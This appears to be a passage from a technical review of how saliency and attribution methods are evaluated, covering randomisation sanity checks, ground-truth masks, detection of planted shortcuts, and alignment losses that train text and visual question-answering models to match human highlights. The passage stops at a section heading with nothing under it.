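The failures in this table are more informative than the successes. If input times gradient misses #0 when BERT's answer depends on it, there is little reason to trust the method with subtler evidence in the same model. But success did not carry over even from one planted shortcut to another. On long reviews, input times gradient had perfect precision for the LSTM with the one-token rule, but only 0.35 when the rule required a second token. Natural reviews spread their evidence over many words, which is a bigger change than adding a second token. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that results on data with known ground truth may not generalise to a user's own dataset. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so the table doesn't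 show how much precision varies between training runs.

### Scrambled networks

A different kind of test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

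Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such a map could overlap well with a person's outline of an object even if the network had learned nothing.

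The results for input times gradient and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. An invented four-pixel image shows why.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Slope, random network | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input times gradient, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
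| Input times gradient, random | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Both maps highlight the two bright pixels when signs are ignored, but they differ in sign at both pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The maps still showed the shape of a bird after several layers were randomized, but the rank correlation between signed maps dropped to about zero almost immediately.

The shape in image maps comes from multiplying by the input, and text has no comparable shape. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight-randomisation test on a BERT sentiment classifier. The integrated gradients maps changed greatly as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer. A word's score is the sum of the scores for each entry of its embedding, so any pattern carried over from the input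 largely cancels out.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can also make a sound method fail. If an image contains only a digit, the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one.

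A method can also pass for the wrong reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined structural similarity, a common measure for comparing maps before and after randomisation. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero and they pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradient maps are often noisy, which helps them in the same way.

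Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on the lake, whatever weights the upper layers have, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In a network with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left the outputs correlated with the original ones. In a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods that had beaten it under randomisation.

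These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. A method should still produce different maps for trained and untrained networks, because a map that looks the same for both cannot show what training added on that task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several other ways of studying a network's internals can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. The paper's title refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

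### Images with exact masks

Computer-generated images also provide known answers, because the program that draws them records which pixels belong to each object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a test set built from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. The test set has 10,000 images, each showing three to ten shapes on a plain grey surface.

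For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers the one object the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions follow the original CLEVR format, and many involve several objects. Each question comes with a program that finds the answer step by step, and the researchers derived masks from these steps. For a question about how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the narrowest mask contains only the cube. A wider mask adds the objects to the left of the cube, and the widest question-based mask contains everything that any step selected, which could include other grey objects.

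They tested ten attribution methods on a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. One of their scores is the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the mask. The table gives the average of this share for the target object and for all objects together, on simple questions the network answered correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions.

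| Attribution method | Share on the target object | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

This nearly reverses the result of the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling a network takes the test too far from the prediction being explained. Their figures partly support guided backpropagation. About 80% of the score it gave to objects fell on the right one (0.58 out of 0.72). An edge detector could not do this, because the right object changes with the question while the picture stays the same.

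Grad-CAM also scores low because its maps are coarse and many of the objects are small. Arras and colleagues took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained, and measured what fraction lay inside the mask. For Grad-CAM this fraction was 0.17 overall but 0.55 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels. The comparison also favours methods with many settings, because the researchers chose the version of each method that did best on these same masks. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average-coloured baseline but 0.27 with a black one, and a user without masks would not know which to pick.

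The masks show what someone needs to look at to answer the question, but the network may have used something else. It could recognise a sphere by its shadow, which the masks leave out, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. It could also judge whether an object is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours. To check the masks, the researchers looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's share on the target barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.87, and they concluded that the masks were valid for the other questions too. But this check relies on the same maps that the masks are supposed to test. More direct evidence would come from editing the pictures, for example by erasing shadows or neighbouring objects, and seeing whether the answer changes.

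### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers know where to look. Someone using a saliency map to find an unknown fault has to draw a conclusion about the model from the highlighted region. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether that inference is justified. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third.

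Only the networks trained on the first version learned a shortcut. Their chance of rating a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. For networks trained on the balanced version, that chance was 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. For five attribution methods, Clark and colleagues measured how strongly each map highlighted the watermark's area compared with the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been linked to the label in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter that ignored the network gave similar results.

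The highlights may have been right for the other networks. Those trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output. Networks trained on the balanced version may have used the watermark to work out what lay underneath it, much as a model can subtract noise in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the saliency scores, which can hide differences between networks. Still, a user who sees a highlighted watermark in such a map can't tell whether the network has learned a shortcut.

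The X-ray experiments in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* support the same conclusion. The researchers added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays the network had placed in other age groups and measured the share that moved to the youngest group. A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved, and as normal if less than 10% did.

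They then compared maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the network that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. Maps from the normal network, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. When the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight, the methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew about the shortcut.

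A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these, maps from the two networks differed noticeably for three of the four methods, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, and were fairly similar for the fourth, guided backpropagation (0.75). The differences are little help in practice, since the user usually has only one network, and even two sound networks can produce different maps.

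In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with maps made by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and saw how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts. Someone has to choose these concepts in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposes a score for how well any type of explanation reveals an unknown shortcut, so that the types can be compared.

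Looking for unusual maps might work better than inspecting them one at a time. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much the image and the text each contribute to the predictions of classifiers that use both. In a test with handwritten digits, a planted mark in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line of text raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. Comparing each prediction with a reference group flagged 81% of the text shortcuts at one threshold, with false alarms on 4.4% of normal digit inputs and 6.7% of normal medical ones. The groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each. The shortcut must also be rare in the reference group, because if nearly every image in a hospital's records had the same tag, a classifier's reliance on that tag would look normal.

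### Known answers for language models

Large language models are harder to test this way because researchers seldom control their training data. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) controls the prompt instead. Each test item has one segment containing the evidence for the answer and another meant to distract, and a good map should give more weight to the evidence when explaining the first token of the answer. As with the CLEVR-XAI masks, however, the model may not need the marked evidence, because the answers include scientific terms and quantities, and it might have learned some of them in training. Replacing the fact in the evidence with an invented one, and keeping only the items where the model's answer changes, would give a more reliable ground truth.

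*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a single edit to test whether SHAP can identify which of a language model's internal features the edit affected. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many separate signals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something and 0.520 when it removed something.

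The known answers here are less certain than in the planted-word tests. The measured output moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions, whereas Bastings and colleagues' models followed the planted rule at least 99.7% of the time. Some of SHAP's errors may therefore come from pairs in which the edit didn't have its intended effect. But that cannot easily explain why removals were harder, since the output moved as expected slightly more often for removals than for insertions.

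## Training text classifiers to match human highlights

An alignment loss can change both a text classifier's predictions and its saliency maps. When both improved in early experiments, researchers usually concluded that the classifier relied more on the words people highlight. Later work tested that conclusion directly.

### The first gains, 2019 to 2022

Some of the largest gains came from training models to ignore shortcuts that the researchers had planted in the data. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues took film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and inserted "text" into every positive training sentence and "video" into every negative one. In a second version, "the" and "a" indicated the label, and in a third, "he" and "she" did. They trained an LSTM on each version and penalised any importance that its saliency map gave to the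 planted words. Their attribution method splits the output score into a part due to chosen words and a remainder, and does so during the model's forward pass. This avoids computing the gradient of a gradient, which is the most computationally demanding part of penalising gradients.

| Planted words | Test accuracy without the penalty | Test accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
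| "the" and "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" and "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The test sentences did not contain the planted pattern, and the last row covers only sentences with one of the two pronouns. As in the Decoy MNIST experiment, the researchers knew exactly which features were misleading. Nobody had to highlight the words that should matter, so the result is better evidence for suppressing a known shortcut than for matching human rationales.

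In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used human explanations to train a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the annotator had explained that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, which identifies "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" as the relevant words. The researchers divided a total weight of one equally among such words. They penalised the squared difference between these weights and the attention from the three heads in BERT's last layer that benefited most.

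Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy on familiar data rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. It rose by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two sets of sentence pairs from other sources, and by 1.59 points on a set designed to defeat simple grammatical rules of thumb, although this last gain was not significant after correction for testing seven datasets. Accuracy stayed at about 31% on a set of deliberately difficult pairs. When the target weights were shuffled among the words, accuracy on familiar data was 89.50%, slightly worse than with ordinary training, so constraining attention was not enough by itself to produce the gain. DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained only 0.1 points on familiar data.

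Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported the most striking results in *ER-Test*. They trained a transformer called BigBird on SST and also tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews and the long film reviews in the Movies dataset. They tried three attribution methods with six measures of mismatch, and trained each combination three times. Many combinations were significantly better on the other datasets, but none were on SST itself. The table shows accuracy when mismatch was measured as the mean absolute difference.

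| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Matching input times gradient | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Matching last-layer attention | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |

Training with another measure of mismatch raised the F1 score on sentence pairs from a new source from 46.2 to 54.2. F1 balances false alarms against misses. Here it is averaged over the labels, and a perfect score is 100.

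Three runs are too few to be sure of the gain on Movies, because the ordinary model's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs at 93.75% and one at 82% would produce the same average and spread, so a single bad run could account for much of the difference. Accuracy on Movies also varied erratically with the amount of highlighting. It was 92.4% when the researchers used highlights for a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% with 15% and 89.8% with 50%. Across the 18 combinations, accuracy ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, so choosing the best one after seeing these results would exaggerate the benefit.

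Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing the highlights with every word that appeared in a standard sentiment dictionary. This did about as well on other datasets (95.8% on Movies with input times gradient and 94.3% with attention), but less well on artificial sentences designed to test particular skills. SST's annotators rated the sentiment of each phrase in a sentence and did not mark reasons for the labels. As Kamp and colleagues explain, a program then picked out the phrases whose rating exceeded that of every smaller phrase inside them. Highlights made this way will often select the same words as a sentiment dictionary, which makes the similar results less surprising.

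### Checking with a different attribution method

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether classifiers trained in this way depend more on the highlighted words. They distinguish guided attribution methods, whose maps are used in the alignment loss, from unguided ones, which are not used in training. A match between a guided map and the highlights shows that the optimisation worked. If the classifier has changed which words it relies on, unguided maps should also match the highlights more closely.

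They used the same kind of transformer as Joshi and colleagues, trained it on 6,920 SST sentences and repeated each experiment 15 times. The guided maps were top-layer attention, input times gradient, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each original word reaches the output. They also computed maps with two unguided methods, ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers. DecompX covers more of the network's components, including those that process each position separately after attention has mixed the words.

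The table shows how well the saliency maps agree with human highlights on SST's validation sentences. The score is the chance, in percent, that a map ranks a randomly chosen highlighted word above a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, so random maps would score 50.

| Map used for checking | Labels only | Guided by top-layer attention | Guided by rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 |
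| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled the agreement between the top-layer attention map and human highlights. ALTI's agreement changed slightly, and that of the other maps barely changed. A version of DecompX that includes the final classification step scored 58.5 before and 58.4 after. Ferreira and colleagues examined the network layer by layer and found that only the top layer's maps had become more human-like.

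Performance on new data still improved slightly. With attention guidance, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp, from 91.2 to 91.9 on IMDB film reviews, and from 83.9 to 84.1 on Amazon reviews of films and television. Only the Yelp gain is more than twice its standard error, estimated from the spread between runs, so the others could plausibly be chance.

The rollout column makes it harder to attribute these gains to the classifier using better evidence. Rollout guidance changed no map by more than about 1.5 points, not even the rollout map. Yet F1 rose to 92.7 on Movies and 94.8 on Yelp, close to the results with attention guidance. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps partly because fewer training runs produce a model that generalises badly. This fits the drop in standard deviation on Movies from 4.4 to 2.4 with attention guidance, and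 the large spread among Joshi and colleagues' ordinary models. An alignment loss could therefore improve average accuracy by stabilising training, without making the classifier use the highlighted words more.

### Why one layer can match by itself

By the top layer, the vector at each position may already contain information from other words, but a map of top-layer attention still labels each position with its original word.

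In an invented example, a two-layer classifier has three positions: a summary token, "wonderful" and "film". In the first layer, the "wonderful" position gives 90% of its attention to "film" and 10% to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the summary token gives all its attention to the "wonderful" position. The top-layer map perfectly matches a person's highlight, with 1 for "wonderful" and 0 for "film", although most of the information that attention brought to the "wonderful" position came from "film".

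Rollout takes account of both layers. Each layer of a transformer also adds a position's old vector to its new one, so rollout averages the attention weights with a direct copy:

Rₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

Here Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and I stands for each position copying itself. Multiplying these tables across layers gives the map. In the first layer, the "wonderful" position now has ½ × 0.1 + ½ = 0.55 of its own word and ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 of "film". In the second layer, the summary token takes half its content from that position and keeps half of its own. The final map gives 0.5 to the summary token itself, 0.275 to "wonderful" and 0.225 to "film", so "film" gets 45% of the weight on the two words.

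Training can therefore lower a loss on top-layer attention by changing the last layer's attention weights, while the lower layers mix words as before. The summary token may also have gathered enough information in the lower layers to determine the label, in which case the last layer's attention matters little. A loss on rollout depends explicitly on every layer's attention weights, so its gradient includes a term for each layer. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this restricts the model more strongly, and that it explains why ordinary training made so little progress on the rollout loss, since matching the highlights would have reduced accuracy too much.

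Earlier evidence from Stacey and colleagues has the same limitation, because they also guided last-layer attention. Their comparison with shuffled targets shows that the content of the explanations affected accuracy, but a change in the guided attention cannot show that the whole network had come to use the targeted words.

### Forcing the whole model to match

In their second experiment, Ferreira and colleagues no longer let training trade agreement against accuracy. They first trained models on the alignment loss alone to find the lowest value it could reach. They then set a bound b close to that value and solved

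minimise the task loss, subject to alignment loss ≤ b

In practice, training automatically adjusts the weight on the alignment loss to keep the loss within the bound. The table shows the change in agreement with human highlights for the guided map and for an unguided map (DecompX), and the change in F1.

| Training | Guided map | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp | F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
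| Labels only | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Top-layer attention forced to match | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Rollout forced to match | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Input times gradient forced to match | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 |

Training top-layer attention to match human highlights barely changed DecompX's agreement with the highlights or the classifier's F1, as expected if the rest of the network can compensate. Training rollout to match them changed every map. Agreement rose from 57.5 to 81.3 for DecompX and from 59.0 to 87.9 for ALTI, and it increased throughout the layers. This is much better evidence that the classifier had come to depend on the highlighted words, but the classifier also performed worse on familiar sentences and on every new dataset. Models trained to make input times gradient match the highlights did worst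 on new data, and their F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs.

The change carried over to other kinds of text. Ferreira and colleagues marked the evidence in 50 Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's drafts, and rollout's agreement with these highlights rose from 37.1 to 69.4. The classifier had learned to weight human-like evidence in a new domain, but it was still less accurate there. Agreement also didn't help to identify good models among the 15 runs, because neither agreement nor F1 on SST predicted F1 on new data.

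Near-complete agreement was harmful in this experiment, but a milder change in reliance could still be useful. The form of the target may also have contributed to the harm. The target gives every highlighted word the same weight, so if "not" and "wonderful" are highlighted in "not a wonderful film", each is assigned half the attention, even if another division would work better. A loss that only required highlighted words to outrank the rest would be less rigid. Ferreira and colleagues suggest learning which layers to guide, or letting the model choose which rationales to use.

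The evidence about which words the models rely on comes from attribution methods, which can be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues checked these methods with removal tests on the ordinary model, where ALTI and DecompX did best, but such tests have the faults described earlier. A more direct check would be to replace highlighted words in new reviews and compare how much each trained model's output changes. The study also covers only one task (sentiment) and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but they did not test any.

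### More tasks and models

Kamp and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks, though they did not check their models with unguided maps. They guided last-layer attention in BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, four small transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters. Their six datasets covered argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, sentence pairs and two grammatical tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a person's name. They split some datasets in several ways, which gave 14 versions in total, and trained each model three times on each version.

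| Model | Versions where average F1 rose (of 14) | Versions with a consistent rise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

Ten of the 56 combinations of model and task show a consistent rise, meaning that the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the two F1 scores lies above 1. Six others show a consistent fall, with the whole interval below 1. Kamp and colleagues warn that intervals from three runs are unreliable.

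The most promising result was for arguments on topics absent from the training data. BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, which nearly closed the gap with its score on familiar topics (0.81). Alignment training is meant to produce this kind of improvement, because human highlights should direct a model away from the vocabulary of one topic. But the other three models got 3% to 7% worse on average in the same test. The largest gain was ModernBERT's 22% on hate speech, but its F1 started at only 0.50 and remained below BERT's score without highlights (0.66). Some large gains may therefore occur because highlights compensate for poor training.

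Several people had annotated each hate speech post. Kamp and colleagues compared training models to match every word that anyone had highlighted with training them to match only the words that everyone had highlighted. The broader selection gave equal or larger gains for all four models, so words that only some annotators highlighted seem to carry useful information.

Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict when highlights would help, but found no significant correlation across the datasets between the highlights' sufficiency and the gain from training. Sufficiency here is the drop in the correct label's probability when the model sees only the highlighted words, so highlights with low scores should be good for training. Within the selected tasks, however, the models often correctly classified the texts with the highest scores, which should have had the least informative highlights.

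Kamp and colleagues therefore propose calling sufficiency "contextual impact". A high value means the surrounding words add a lot to the prediction, and a negative value means they interfere with it. In their example sentence, the highlighted words "the greatest family-oriented" are more convincing alone than in context. On this reading, the score describes how highlighted and unhighlighted words interact, and indicates little about how useful the highlights would be for training.

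The reinterpretation is reasonable, but part of the supporting evidence follows from arithmetic. With two labels, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means it classified the text correctly. A score below −0.5 is possible only if it classified the text wrongly. Kamp and colleagues report exactly these thresholds for BERT on argument detection and treat them as a finding about the score's extremes. A better test would compare texts with the same full-text probability.

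### Highlights or more labels?

Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how long it takes as well as how much it improves the classifier. Joshi and colleagues timed online workers on 200 SST sentences. Choosing a label took an average of 141 seconds, highlighting the reasons for a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. They then simulated spending extra time on a training set of 1,000 labelled sentences. Averaged over their tests, half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 sentences, helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615.

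On IMDB reviews, highlights did better than labels after half an hour only because they reduced accuracy less. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.8% with highlighting and to 86.2% with labelling. Joshi and colleagues suspect that their workers labelled sentences differently from the original annotators, so that a few new examples introduced a distribution shift. After 48 hours, labelling gave higher accuracy than highlighting, at 89.7% against 88.2%.

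A much larger comparison also favours labels over highlights. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner and colleagues trained models to identify which of 69 primary sites a cancer pathology report describes. They had 87,252 training reports and 96,679 highlights, which specialists had made while checking an automatic coding system. They added each highlight to the training set as a separate short text with the same label as its report.

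Unlike training with an alignment loss, this method does not use saliency maps or penalise the model for relying on words outside the highlights. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried using the highlights as attention masks and as labels for individual words, but both did worse than adding the highlights as separate examples.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1, averaged over cancer sites |
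|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| Reports and 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, but the extra reports clearly helped. A second, more complex model showed the same order, with accuracies of 0.900, 0.904 and 0.908. Adding only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common sites generally reduced overall performance.

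Equal numbers of reports and highlights do not necessarily involve equal amounts of information or work, since the average report has nearly 600 words and the average highlight about 14. The highlights also came from cases where a specialist had disagreed with the coding system's first suggestion, so they may not represent reports in general. The comparison is still useful for anyone deciding how to improve accuracy with a large collection of unlabelled reports, and the researchers recommend labelling more reports.

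Another of their tests suggests why the highlights added so little. A model trained only on highlights reached an accuracy of 0.801 on full reports. A model trained on reports with the highlighted words deleted reached 0.881, almost the same as with complete reports. The highlighted words are good evidence for a person, but the rest of a report usually contains enough other evidence to identify the site. When a classifier can learn a task well without relying on the words a specialist would choose, there is little reason to expect a large gain from pointing them out.

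### Agreement across demographic groups

Improving average agreement can still leave some people with worse explanations than others. In hate speech moderation, maps may match human highlights more closely for posts about women than for posts about refugees, so a reviewer who uses the maps to decide borderline cases would get less help with posts about refugees. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured this difference in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts labelled with human highlights and the groups each post targets. They averaged the agreement between maps and highlights for each of eight groups, and defined the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

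Talukdar and colleagues trained a transformer called RoBERTa with two added parts. One predicts which words people highlighted, and training penalises its errors. The penalty applies to this part's predictions, so it does not directly require the saliency maps to match the highlights. The other part predicts the targeted group from the model's internal summary of the post, and training alters the shared layers to make this harder. They then computed saliency maps with integrated gradients and SHAP, which were not used in training. The agreement scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a map ranks highlighted words above the rest.

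| Training | Agreement, integrated gradients | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 74.8% |
| With highlight prediction | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 75.6% |
| With group information suppressed | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 75.9% |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 76.3% |

Training the classifier to predict human highlights raised its agreement with them but barely narrowed the gap. Most of the narrowing came from suppressing group information. Increasing the weight on suppression eventually lowered accuracy somewhat. Doubling the weight reduced the average gap to 0.024 and accuracy to 75.8%.

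The accuracy gain is hard to judge because it is about 1.5 points or about 7, depending on the baseline. The full method scores 76.3% in both comparisons. The model trained only on labels scores 74.8% in this one, but ordinary RoBERTa scores 69.2% in the paper's main comparison. Estimates for the smaller groups, such as refugees, are also less certain, and the gap depends entirely on the two most extreme groups.

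Unlike the maps in Ferreira and colleagues' first experiment, these unguided maps moved slightly towards human highlights. That does not establish that the classifier bases its labels on the highlighted words, because the shared layers could encode which words people would mark for use by the highlight predictor, while the label depends partly on something else. Talukdar and colleagues caution that closer agreement with people does not guarantee a causal interpretation. Maps for posts about two different groups could be equally convincing even if the classifier treats the mere name of one group as evidence of hate. Replacing group names in otherwise identical posts would show whether it does.

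## Training image models to match human highlights

Alignment training appeared to work especially well in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a picture. Gains reached almost ten percentage points on shifted data. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then got practically the same gains by training networks to match random highlights.

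### Questions whose usual answers change

A network can answer many visual question answering (VQA) questions without using the picture. In a standard dataset, "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport", so a network can learn to output "tennis" regardless of the image. This shortcut also works on ordinary test questions, because the same answers are common there.

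*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced *VQA under Changing Priors* (VQA-CP), a benchmark on which the shortcut fails. It redistributes the questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the frequency of answers to each type of question differs between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most common sport in training and "volleyball" the most common in the test. Every existing model tested did much worse under this split. UpDn, the network that most later studies used, answers about 63% of questions correctly on VQA v2 but only about 40% on VQA-CP.

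UpDn uses an object detector to pick out regions of the picture, typically 36, and describe each one with a list of numbers. It then gives each region an attention weight based on the question and chooses an answer from the weighted regions and the question together. Its saliency map therefore has one score per region rather than one per pixel.

### HINT and SCR

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained UpDn with human attention maps, which existed for about 6% of the questions. People had made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. HINT gives each region a human score based on how much of this attention fell inside it. To get the network's own score for a region, HINT takes the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's description and sums its entries.

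The two kinds of score are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. For every pair of regions that the network ranks differently from people, the loss grows by the difference between the network's scores for the two regions. Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the scores are as follows.

| Region | Human score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 0.1 |
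| Produce stand | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shopper | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The network wrongly ranks the stand and the shopper above the bananas, so the loss is (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5. It ranks the stand above the shopper, as people do, so that pair adds nothing to the loss.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to attention weights instead of gradients left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore the regions that receive attention. When they masked one region at a time, the changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores and 0.10 with attention. Ferreira and colleagues later found a similar problem in text classifiers. But a correlation of 0.48 is moderate, and summing gradient entries has the same weakness as averaging them, which did badly in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

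Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, relaxed the requirement to match the full human ranking. Their method, SCR, starts with a set of six objects that should include the important one. One loss penalises the network unless at least one object in this set influences the correct answer as much as any object outside it. A second loss penalises the network when the important object influences a wrong answer more than the correct one. In their example, the network answers "What is the man eating?" with "hot dog", a more common answer in training, when the correct answer is "banana". The banana in the image can influence the answer "hot dog" more than the answer "banana".

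Wu and Mooney took the candidate objects from three sources. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.2% with the human attention maps, 49.5% with the nouns in people's written explanations, and 48.5% with the nouns in the question and answer. The last source required no human explanations, and its sets contained on average only 57% of the objects from the written explanations, yet it produced about nine tenths of the largest gain.

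### Random regions work as well

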